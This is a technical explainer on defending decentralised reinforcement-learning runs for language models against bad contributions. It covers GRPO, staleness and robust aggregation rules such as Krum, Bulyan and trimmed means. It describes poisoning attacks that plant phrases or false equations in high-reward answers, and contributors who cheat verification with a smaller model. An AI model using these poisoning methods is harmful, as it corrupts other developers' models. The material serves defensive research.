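# Byzantine-robust aggregation and outlier filtering for contributions to reinforcement learning

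## How an open reinforcement learning run uses work from strangers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It is now a standard late stage in training large language models, and it takes a lot of computation because the model must write a great deal of text to learn from. Some organisers now spread that writing over computers they do not own, so they have no particular reason to assume that the work they receive is honestly produced, up to date or complete. One defence, Byzantine-robust aggregation, combines many contributions in a way that limits the effect of a few bad ones. Another, outlier filtering, discards suspicious contributions before the model learns from them.

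*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an open run in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from volunteers' machines around the world. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a smaller run that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that registers and pays participants. Covenant AI, the company behind grail, left Bittensor in April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

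### From a score to a change in the model

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. A rollout, called a "trajectory" in older papers, is one complete attempt at a task, including its tokens and its reward, which is a number. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can compute the reward by returning 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

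A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that its expected reward goes up. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, write it in the classical form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\cdot\mid\theta)}\left[\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau\mid\theta)\,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward and J for the expected reward. For each rollout, the trainer finds the parameter change that would make it more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. It can't average over every possible rollout, so it uses a batch, which makes the estimate noisy.

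One way to reduce the noise is to measure each rollout against a baseline. The result is the rollout's advantage: how much better or worse it did than expected. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which now dominates the training of reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average:

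$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210, and the policy writes four answers, one of which is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if someone also scores "200" as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
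| 210 | 1 | +1.73 | +1 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.58 | +1 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 420 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

The last column is there because advantages are relative, so a false score for one rollout also distorts the advantages of the others. Training now reinforces the wrong answer 200, the right answer loses over two-fifths of its weight, and the remaining wrong answers get a larger penalty than they would with correct scores.

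If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, however much computing went into it. When the scores are nearly all the same, the standard deviation is small, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by it enlarges the advantages. GRPO therefore gives rare successes a lot of weight. A single success among sixteen answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in a group that is half right.

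The advantage multiplies the policy-gradient term. With q for the prompt, o_i for the i-th answer, T_i for the number of tokens in it and π_θ for the policy's token probabilities, the update direction for one group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\right)$$

Every token in an answer gets the same Â_i, whether it belongs to the steps that led to 210 or to an irrelevant remark halfway through.

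This version assumes that the rollouts came from the policy that is now learning from them, and often they did not. The trainer may make several updates from one batch, and a remote machine may have written its answers with weights that the trainer has since replaced. The usual correction, which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out plainly, is to weight the advantage so that the update approximates one made from fresh rollouts. The weight is the importance ratio:

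$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

If the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the ratio ρ is 1.5. It is 1 when the two policies are the same. GRPO maximises the average of ρ times Â, and the gradient of ρ is ρ∇log π, so the term above is multiplied by ρ. The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* also clips the ratio, to limit how much one token can affect an update, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

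For the "old" policy in its ratio, INTELLECT-2's trainer used the policy from the start of its own optimisation step, not the one the remote machine had used to write the answer. The ratio therefore did not correct for the delay between the two.

### One training step

In an open run, workers generate rollouts, validators check them, and a trainer uses the accepted rollouts to produce a new version of the policy. In INTELLECT-2 only the workers belonged to outsiders. The organiser trusted the validators and the training cluster.

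A worker downloads the current weights and takes a set of prompts. It samples a group of answers to each prompt (sixteen in INTELLECT-2) and uploads them with evidence of which model generated them. A validator inspects all or a random part of the upload, then accepts or rejects it. The trainer collects accepted answers until it has a full batch in which the scores within each group vary, then computes the advantages and updates the parameters. Workers then download the new weights.

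In INTELLECT-2, broadcasting 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, the first file of rollouts arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast ended, validators typically finished their checks in less than a minute, and a full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the broadcast. The trainer's own work also took about 22 minutes.

The phases overlap because most of the hardware would be idle most of the time if each party waited for the others. Workers generate the next batch of rollouts with older weights while the trainer is still learning from the last batch. This causes staleness, which is the number of training steps between the policy version that produced a rollout and the version that learns from it. INTELLECT-2's rollouts were two or more steps old. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes staleness an explicit setting in a system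 with one central trainer and many remote workers. Each rollout carries a version number, and the trainer discards those that lag by more than a chosen number of steps.

grail overlaps checking with training too. It runs in windows of about six minutes, and the trainer learns from a window's rollouts while the validators are still checking them. A bad rollout can thus reach the model before anyone has caught it. Templar Research accept this, on the grounds that penalties follow in the next window and that one window of bad data did not destabilise training in their experiments. That is some comfort about crashes, though an update made from bad rollouts stays in the weights after the culprit has gone.

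### Why outsiders do the generating

Generation usually takes most of the time and computation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 49% of the time of a training step on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning. The paper cites other measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, where outputs are very long, over 90%. In INTELLECT-2 the workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

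Generating rollouts is also the part of the run that best tolerates a slow connection. Workers don't need to communicate with one another, and they send back text. By contrast, several trainers working together would have to exchange gradients, which Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put at 128 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating also takes less memory than training, so consumer graphics cards can do it, and a slow machine just contributes fewer rollouts.

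Most of the data goes from the trainer to the workers, and the amount is shrinking. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights, at the numerical precision workers use, do not change from one training step to the next. By sending only the changes, they cut a 14-gigabyte download to 140 megabytes with no loss.

Song and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning does not depend on where its rollouts come from. This seems right as a point about cost, but it assumes that the rollouts are genuine. The only sanity check they describe on incoming rollouts is for data in the wrong format, which may be enough for machines that an organiser has hired but would not be enough for rollouts from strangers.

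### Byzantine workers and the plain average

The standard worst case in distributed computing is a Byzantine worker, which may send anything, through fault or malice. The name comes from an old problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that such workers know the whole system, including what the honest workers have sent, and that they may coordinate what they send.

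Byzantine behavior also includes accidental faults. Fan and colleagues mention robots with hardware trouble and hospitals with inaccurate records. They also allow a worker to be Byzantine in one round and honest in the next, so past honesty doesn't guarantee future honesty. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so a method that withstands it will also withstand milder faults.

No method can withstand an unlimited number of Byzantine workers. The tolerated fraction is the largest share of Byzantine workers at which a method's guarantee still holds. For the method of Fan and colleagues, the share must stay below one half. Such guarantees assume that the organiser can count participants, but one party can make the count unreliable by controlling many accounts, known as Sybil identities. For example, one party with eleven accounts would outnumber ten honest workers.

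Even without fake accounts, the malicious share of participants can differ greatly from the malicious share of the data. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked GRPO training with a quarter of the participants malicious, and noted that what mattered was the share of malicious answers, not the number of machines. On grail, a single data-centre card running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the most productive participant sent more than 7,000, as many as about fifty-five ordinary accounts.

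In most of the theory, each worker computes a policy gradient from its own rollouts and sends the gradient instead of the rollouts. An aggregation rule then combines the gradients into one update. The obvious rule is to take the mean, but a single Byzantine worker is enough to corrupt it.

Take three workers and one parameter. The honest workers propose changes of 1.0 and 1.2. The Byzantine worker would like the average to be −10, so it sends −32.2:

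$$\frac{1.0 + 1.2 - 32.2}{3} = -10$$

An attacker can set the average to any target by multiplying that target by the number of workers and subtracting the sum of what the others sent. In a model with billions of parameters, the attacker can do this for each parameter separately. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the rule is a weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight, one Byzantine worker can force any result. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number. Keeping the honest values secret does not help much either. An attacker who guesses that they are near 1 and sends −32 still moves the average to about −10.

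An organiser could refuse numbers as extreme as −32.2, but a competent attacker would then send something less conspicuous.

### What an attacker may be after

Some attackers want to keep training from converging, or at least slow it down, which is the aim Fan and colleagues assume. The worker that sends −32.2 serves this aim well. Faulty hardware can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

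Other contributors want to be paid without doing the work. Jaghouar and colleagues expected this in INTELLECT-2. Long answers cost more to generate, so an operator has a reason to cut them off early or write them with a smaller model. Templar Research encountered the problem on grail, where some operators generated their answers with a small model and ran the required one only over the finished text, which was enough to pass a check on the model's internal state. Others altered the first few tokens of an answer to leak the solution. These operators presumably did not intend to harm the model, but their rollouts were still bad training data. Once the solution had been leaked, there was nothing left to reason about, and the completions became much shorter.

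The remaining aim is to teach the model unwanted behaviour while it goes on learning its task. Blagoev and colleagues define their attacker as one who does this without lowering the reward. They inserted a stray phrase or a false equation into answers that still scored 1. Every token shares the answer's advantage, so training reinforces the insertion together with the solution. In another version, the attacker tries to make the model needlessly long-winded, and so expensive to run. For this they sampled eighty answers to each question and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. That takes more computing than an honest worker does, so such an attacker is unlikely to be deterred by losing a payment.

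## Choosing what contributors send: rollouts or policy updates

An organiser must first decide whether workers should upload the rollouts they generate, or compute a policy update from them and upload only the update. This choice limits what a dishonest worker can put into the run and what others can check.

### Who computes the gradient

Researchers call the theory's usual arrangement, in which workers send updates to a central server, federated reinforcement learning. With g_i for worker i's update, AR for the aggregation rule and η for the step size, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, write the server's step in each round as

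$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\mathrm{AR}(g_1,\dots,g_n)$$

Fang and colleagues argue for keeping the rollouts on the worker's machine because sending them is too demanding for small connected devices and because some data, such as medical records, is too sensitive to share.

For language models, however, sending rollouts takes less bandwidth than sending updates. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per training step. If they averaged 5,000 tokens at four bytes each, the text for the whole step would be about 82 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the 128-gigabyte gradient that every worker would otherwise have to send. The main remaining reason to send updates is privacy.

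*Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the federated design to a 3-billion-parameter language model. Each of five workers had maths problems of one difficulty level. In each of twelve rounds, a worker trained its own copy of the model for five steps and sent back the result. Sending only the parameters that had changed, fewer than 4% of the total, cut each upload from 6,794 to 645 megabytes. The final model averaged 39.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for ordinary averaging weighted by dataset size and 40.2% for one trainer with all the data.

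Part of the improvement came from weighting each worker by the spread of its rewards. If σ_k is the standard deviation that worker k reports, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Weighting by σ_k makes sense among honest workers, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. But the server never sees the rewards, so it has to trust the σ_k each worker reports. Suppose four honest workers report 0.2 and a fifth reports 0.5, roughly the largest value possible with rewards of 0 and 1. The fifth gets 38% of the weight instead of 20%. If the server doesn't cap σ_k, the fifth worker can report 100 and get 99%. The main experiments of Guo and colleagues involve only honest workers, so they show that the design trains well but provide little evidence about its security.

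In INTELLECT-2 and grail, contributors send rollouts and a trusted trainer computes the gradient. INTELLECT-2's trainer also recomputed every token's probability because the values from the workers' generation software were not numerically stable.

A peer-to-peer network has no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the company Gensyn, in which every node trains its own model on a mixture of its own rollouts and other nodes'. Nodes exchange rollouts as plain text, and the recipient recomputes the rewards and token probabilities as if its own model had written the answers. In a test with eight small models, nodes that took half of their training data from others accumulated 94% more reward than nodes that trained alone. Taking three-quarters from others gave about 13% less reward than taking half, and the models repeatedly learned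 and forgot. Amico and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker nodes' answers holding back stronger nodes, so even honest rollouts can do some harm in this setup. The sender also supplies the question and its correct answer, so a recomputed reward is only as reliable as that answer, unless the recipient has its own copy.

### What a Byzantine worker can submit

A worker that sends updates can submit any vector. The server can reject one that has the wrong dimension or is absurdly large, but it can't tell whether the rest were computed from real rollouts unless it sees the rollouts.

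A worker that sends rollouts can submit only strings of tokens. The trainer can rescore each string and compute its probability under the weights the worker should have used. An attacker then has much less control over the size of the update, because no advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed 3.87. The update's direction must also be one that some string of tokens produces. These limits hold only if someone does the recomputing. INTELLECT-2's workers reported their own rewards, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe for those rewards is that they fall within set bounds.

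It is unclear how much accepting only rollouts helps. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied federated systems that learn a shared model and a personal one for each user. They proved that if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending a convergent series of false gradients, it can also get arbitrarily close to that target by supplying false data, even if a trusted centre computes all the gradients. The proof requires convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum. Language models' losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them.

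Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on image classifiers. An image in their dataset has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical neural network, so most malicious gradients can't be produced by any image. The attacker instead chose a harmful gradient and searched for images whose gradient came close to it. This technique is called gradient inversion. It was developed to reconstruct private training data from the gradients that workers share, so it also weakens the privacy argument for sending updates. With as few as 1% of the data points poisoned, the attack reduced a classifier to random guessing. False data was less effective overall than false gradients, but the worst outcome was the same.

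Those attackers knew the model's weights, as workers in an open run do, and could adapt at every step. They could also choose the labels. In a run that assigns the prompts and recomputes the rewards, an attacker chooses only the text, so such attacks are probably less dangerous there.

### Aggregating rollouts by contributor

In a post about their attacks on decentralised GRPO, Blagoev and colleagues argue that robust aggregation rules were designed for numerical updates and are "not directly applicable" when workers exchange text. This is true of the text as it arrives, since two written solutions have no median. But the trainer has to turn the text into gradients anyway, and it can keep those gradients separate. If D_k is the set of rollouts from contributor k, and u_i is the term that rollout i adds to the GRPO update, then

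$$g_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{i\in D_k}u_i$$

The trainer can then apply any aggregation rule to g_1, …, g_n, as a federated server would, except that a trusted machine has computed every vector. Bouaziz and colleagues used a similar setup for images, in which the learner computed a gradient for each submitted image and combined the gradients with Multi-Krum, a rule that averages the vectors closest to their neighbours. Their attack succeeded against that rule too.

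*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that robust estimation can also work on reported experience, without gradients. The method averages each contributor's reports and computes a confidence interval around each average. It then finds the largest set of contributors whose intervals share a common point and uses only their reports. It also caps the weight of the largest batches so that a very productive contributor can't dominate. The estimate is robust as long as fewer than half of the contributors are Byzantine, but the guarantee for learning a policy online requires that no more than about a third are.

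Knowing which contributor sent each report can greatly reduce the error. Chen and colleagues show that if each contributor sends n reports instead of one, the error shrinks by a factor of √n, so a hundred reports each make it ten times smaller. The error shrinks because honest contributors' averages cluster more tightly, which leaves an attacker less room to distort the result. The proofs cover small problems whose situations and actions fit in a table, which a language model's do not, but they show that aggregation does not always need workers to send gradients.

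Aggregation might catch a poisoned phrase that the model would hardly ever write, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, but a plausible error would be harder to detect. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to that token's own output score is 1 − p, where p is its probability, so a token with p = 0.001 contributes almost 1 and one with p = 0.99 contributes 0.01. Blagoev and colleagues did not test this defence. They considered discarding completions with outlying rewards but decided against it, because a model early in training needs its few unusual successes. The same objection applies to discarding unusual gradients.

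### The cost for a 32-billion-parameter model

With a plain mean, the trainer can add each gradient to a running total and store only that total. Most robust rules need all the gradients at once. An ordinary trainer for a 32-billion-parameter model holds about 512 gigabytes: 128 for the full-precision weights, 256 for the usual optimiser's two running averages, and 128 for the gradient. Storing a separate gradient for each contributor would raise this to about 2.4 terabytes for sixteen contributors and about 13 terabytes for a hundred. Compression would not help much, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradient entries are non-zero. The sparsity they exploit appears only later, when rounding removes most of the tiny changes to the weights.

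Comparing gradients adds little computation. Each rollout still needs one forward and one backward pass, however the trainer groups the results. Comparing every pair among sixteen gradients takes about 10¹³ operations, while a training step on 512 rollouts of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁷, so the comparisons add less than 0.01%.

If memory is the obstacle, the trainer could reduce each gradient to a short random projection and use the projections to choose contributors, since they roughly preserve the distances between gradients. It would then need a second pass to compute the gradient from the chosen contributors' rollouts, which could nearly double the trainer's time per step in a run like INTELLECT-2. This method would work only for rules that select whole contributors, not for a median taken parameter by parameter.

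A more serious problem is that each gradient would be based on very little data. INTELLECT-2 split its 4,096 rollouts into eight updates of 512. With sixteen answers per prompt, that is 32 prompts per update, or two for each of sixteen contributors. Honest gradients based on two prompts would differ a great deal, so a malicious one could easily go unnoticed. With a hundred contributors, there would be less than one prompt each. The organiser could combine all 256 prompts into one large update, but the model would then be updated once instead of eight times.

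For grail's 1.5-billion-parameter model, sixteen gradients would need only 96 gigabytes, so memory is much less of a constraint on small runs.

### When workers answer different prompts

Robust rules work by assuming that honest workers roughly agree. If their prompts differ, an honest worker can look like an attacker. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement with two numbers, G and B. Writing H for the set of honest workers, ∇L_i for worker i's gradient and ∇L_H for the honest average, they require

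$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i-\nabla L_H\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

G covers disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero, and B covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. They proved that the tolerated fraction for any method is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

which is one half when B is 0, a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. Below that limit some error is still unavoidable. With f Byzantine workers out of n, it is at least proportional to

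$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

With four Byzantine workers out of twenty, the coefficient of G² is 0.33 when B² is 0, 0.5 when B² is 1 and 1 when B² is 2. When B² reaches 3, no guarantee is possible. The proof constructs two situations where the server receives identical information but different workers are honest, so whatever the server does is wrong in at least one of them. The proof uses smooth, strongly convex losses, which are simpler than a language model's, so there is little reason to expect better results in practice.

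How prompts are assigned therefore matters. INTELLECT-2 drew each worker's prompts from one dataset, using a seed computed from the worker's address, the step number and its count of earlier submissions. Workers could not pick easy problems, and their expected gradients were the same. Their actual gradients differed only through sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce. In Fed-GRPO the differences were systematic. The reward spread varied up to fourfold between workers in the same round, and more data would not have removed the gap. A robust rule might well discard the contribution of the worker with the hardest problems, which no other worker could replace. When attackers can only mislabel data and honest workers' data differ widely, the plain mean may even be more robust than the robust rules. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026)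 studies this idea for networks without a central server.

Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In a vertical run, each worker generates the whole group of answers to each of its own prompts. In a horizontal run, all workers share the same prompts and each generates part of every group. With 32 prompts, twelve answers per prompt and four workers, each worker generates 96 answers, either twelve to each of eight prompts (vertical) or three to each of the 32 (horizontal). Vertical runs don't require workers to agree on prompts, while horizontal runs give more varied answers to each prompt.

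A vertical attacker controls every answer in a group, and therefore the group's advantages. If k of the G answers are correct, the positive advantages add up to √(k(G − k)), which is largest when k is half of G. The attacker's best plan is therefore to make half of the answers correct but poisoned and fill the rest with nonsense. Blagoev and colleagues also concluded that half is best, and found that vertical attacks still worked at low malicious shares where horizontal attacks failed. If workers can choose their prompts, the attacker can also pick prompts that suit the attack. INTELLECT-2's seeds prevent this.

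Horizontal runs suit aggregation better because honest gradients come from the same prompts. However, the contributors share a baseline, so an attacker can change the honest contributors' advantages. Suppose one of nine honest answers is correct, which gives it an advantage of 2.83 among those nine. If an attacker adds three correct but poisoned answers, the advantage of the honest correct answer falls to 1.41, and each poisoned answer has the same advantage. Computing a separate gradient for each contributor does not undo this, because the gradients still use the changed advantages. The trainer could compute each contributor's advantages from its own answers alone, but three answers make a very noisy baseline.

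For a language model trained on public prompts, sending rollouts looks better than sending policy updates in almost every respect. Sending updates makes sense mainly when the data must stay with its owner.

| | Workers send rollouts | Workers send policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | About 20 kilobytes for a 5,000-token rollout | 128 gigabytes per worker per round for a 32-billion-parameter model, uncompressed; Guo and colleagues cut uploads for a 3-billion-parameter model about elevenfold without loss |
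| Privacy | The recipient sees every prompt and answer | Raw data stays with the worker, but gradient inversion may recover some of it |
| What can be verified | Assigned prompt, reward, token probabilities and, with suitable evidence, the model used | Size and format of the vector, but not whether it came from genuine rollouts |
| Defences open | Checks on each rollout, comparison of answers, and aggregation of gradients computed for each contributor | Aggregation rules and limits on the size of an update |

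## Choosing an aggregation rule and the fraction of bad contributors it tolerates

The trainer needs a rule for combining updates, whether workers send them or the trainer computes them from each worker's rollouts. The plain mean fails if even one worker is Byzantine. The alternatives differ in how many Byzantine workers they tolerate, how much computation they need and how much error they leave. Below, n is the number of workers, f the number of Byzantine workers, d the number of parameters and x_i the update from worker i.

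A small example helps to compare the rules. Seven workers propose changes to two parameters, and the last two workers are Byzantine.

| Worker | Update |
|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.7) |
| B | (1.2, 1.0) |
| C | (0.8, 0.9) |
| D | (1.1, 1.3) |
| E | (0.9, 1.1) |
| F (Byzantine) | (−5, −7) |
| G (Byzantine) | (−7, −5) |

The honest updates average (1, 1), but the mean of all seven is (−1, −1), so the two attackers have reversed the direction of training.

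### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values proposed for a parameter. The trimmed mean drops the c largest and c smallest values, where c should be at least f, and averages the rest. With U_k for the workers whose values remain for parameter k, it is

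$$\frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{i\in U_k}x_{i,k}$$

The first parameter's values, in order, are −7, −5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is 0.9. Trimming two values from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which also average 0.9. For the second parameter, the median is 0.9 and the trimmed mean is 0.87. Both rules now give an update in the right direction, but their results are slightly low because the false values are all at the bottom of each list and the values trimmed from the top are honest.

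Suppose each honest worker averages b independent samples. For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean leaves an error in the learned parameters of order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt b}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nb}}$$

and that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The first term comes from the attackers and the second from ordinary sampling noise. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, and 100 samples each, the terms are 0.020 and 0.022. Recruiting more workers with the same Byzantine share shrinks only the second term, while more samples per worker shrink both. The median has an extra term of order 1/b, so it suits workers with very little data less well.

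These results assume that gradients rarely take extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the error of both rules can reach σ√(fd/n) if the only assumption is that the honest updates' standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. The best possible error is then σ√(f/n), which is smaller by a factor of √d because small errors in many parameters add up under both rules. For a 32-billion-parameter model √d is about 179,000, which makes the worst-case guarantee useless in practice.

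### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

Each update pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, however far away it is, so two Byzantine updates cannot outweigh five honest ones. In the example, the geometric median is about (0.84, 0.90). There is no general formula for it, so the trainer must approximate it in repeated passes over the updates. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) proposed a version that first averages the workers' updates in groups. Averaging reduces the noise, but as Yin and colleagues point out, one Byzantine worker in every group is enough to defeat the method.

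Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, returns one of the submitted updates. An obvious way to pick one is to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can beat that rule together: one sends a remote vector that drags the overall average away, and the other sends the new average. Krum avoids this by ignoring remote vectors. Each update's score is

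$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

where N_i contains the n − f − 2 updates nearest to x_i, and the lowest score wins. In the example each worker has three such neighbours. For E, the squared distances to C, D and B are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, so its score is 0.23. The other honest workers score between 0.30 and 0.43, and the attackers score about 200. Krum therefore returns E's update, (0.9, 1.1). Comparing every pair takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations.

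Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, and it also requires that honest updates are not too noisy. If g is the true gradient and S the typical distance of an honest update from it, the condition is η(n, f) · S < ‖g‖, with

$$\eta(n,f)=\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For seven workers with two Byzantine, η is 7.3. The honest updates in the example lie about 0.24 from their average, and 7.3 times 0.24 is 1.8, which exceeds the gradient's length of 1.41, so the theorem did not guarantee that Krum would select a good update, although it did. With four Byzantine workers out of twenty, η is 9.5, so the noise must be less than about a tenth of the gradient. Workers who have answered only two prompts each are unlikely to meet that condition. Even when it holds at first, the gradient shrinks as training converges, so the theorem guarantees only that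 the model reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

Krum also discards every update but one. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and with m = 5 it returns exactly (1, 1) in the example. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower version that reruns Krum after removing each selected update, but left the one-pass version unproven. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that the one-pass version is robust for any m up to n − f. When f is small compared with n, their error bound for Multi-Krum is lower than their bound for Krum once m exceeds about 17% of the workers. This agrees with practice, where Multi-Krum has long been more popular than Krum.

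### Bulyan and centred clipping

Distance is a weak test when there are many parameters. If honest updates differ by about σ in each of d parameters, the distance between them is about σ√d. An attacker can put that whole distance into a single parameter without its update looking farther away than an honest one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduces Bulyan to prevent this. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

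Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. At least 2f + 3 updates then survive the first stage, and at most f of those are Byzantine, so honest values are a clear majority for every parameter. This limits how far an attacker can shift each parameter to the order of σ/√d. However, Bulyan tolerates a lower fraction of Byzantine workers, just under a quarter. Seven workers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine worker, but tolerating the two in the example would require eleven.

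Centred clipping, proposed by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keeps every update but limits its influence. It begins with an estimate v, usually the previous step's aggregate, and moves it by

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

The rule counts an update in full if it is within distance τ of v, and otherwise shortens its difference from v to length τ. Together, f attackers can therefore move the result by at most fτ/n in one pass. With τ = 1, repeated passes over the example settle at (0.72, 0.72), which is further from the honest average than the other robust rules' results but still in the right direction. A smaller τ would limit the attackers more, but it would also slow v's approach to the honest updates if v starts far from them. The published proof covers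 Byzantine fractions up to one tenth.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine clipping with worker momentum, in which each worker submits a running average of its gradients:

$$m_i^{t}=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{t}$$

With β = 0.9 and independent noise at each step, the spread of the honest submissions falls to about 23% of its original size. A bias that an attacker repeats at every step doesn't average out, so it is easier to distinguish from the remaining noise. The method works best with a stable set of workers, because a newcomer to an open run has no history to average. If the trainer computes the gradients, it must also store a momentum vector for every contributor.

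### What each rule guarantees

A common way to compare rules is the robustness coefficient κ. The trainer does not know which workers are honest, so the definition considers every possible set S of n − f updates. Writing x̄_S for the average of the set and F for the rule's output, κ is a number for which

$$\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

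always holds. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The table combines bounds from Bareilles and colleagues for Krum and Multi-Krum with those that Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) list in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* for the medians and the trimmed mean. Bulyan and centred clipping have guarantees of a different form. In the row for clipping, C is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates.

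| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine workers out of 20 | Cost, in order of magnitude | Remaining error | κ bound for 4 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | f = 0 | 0 | nd | Unlimited if f > 0 | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | 9 | nd | κ ≤ 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean, c = f | n > 2f | 9 | nd | κ ≤ 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.7 |
| Geometric median | n > 2f | 9 | nd per pass | κ ≤ 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.1 |
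| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 8 | n²d | κ ≤ 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | n > 2f | 9 | n²d | κ ≤ (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 4.4 |
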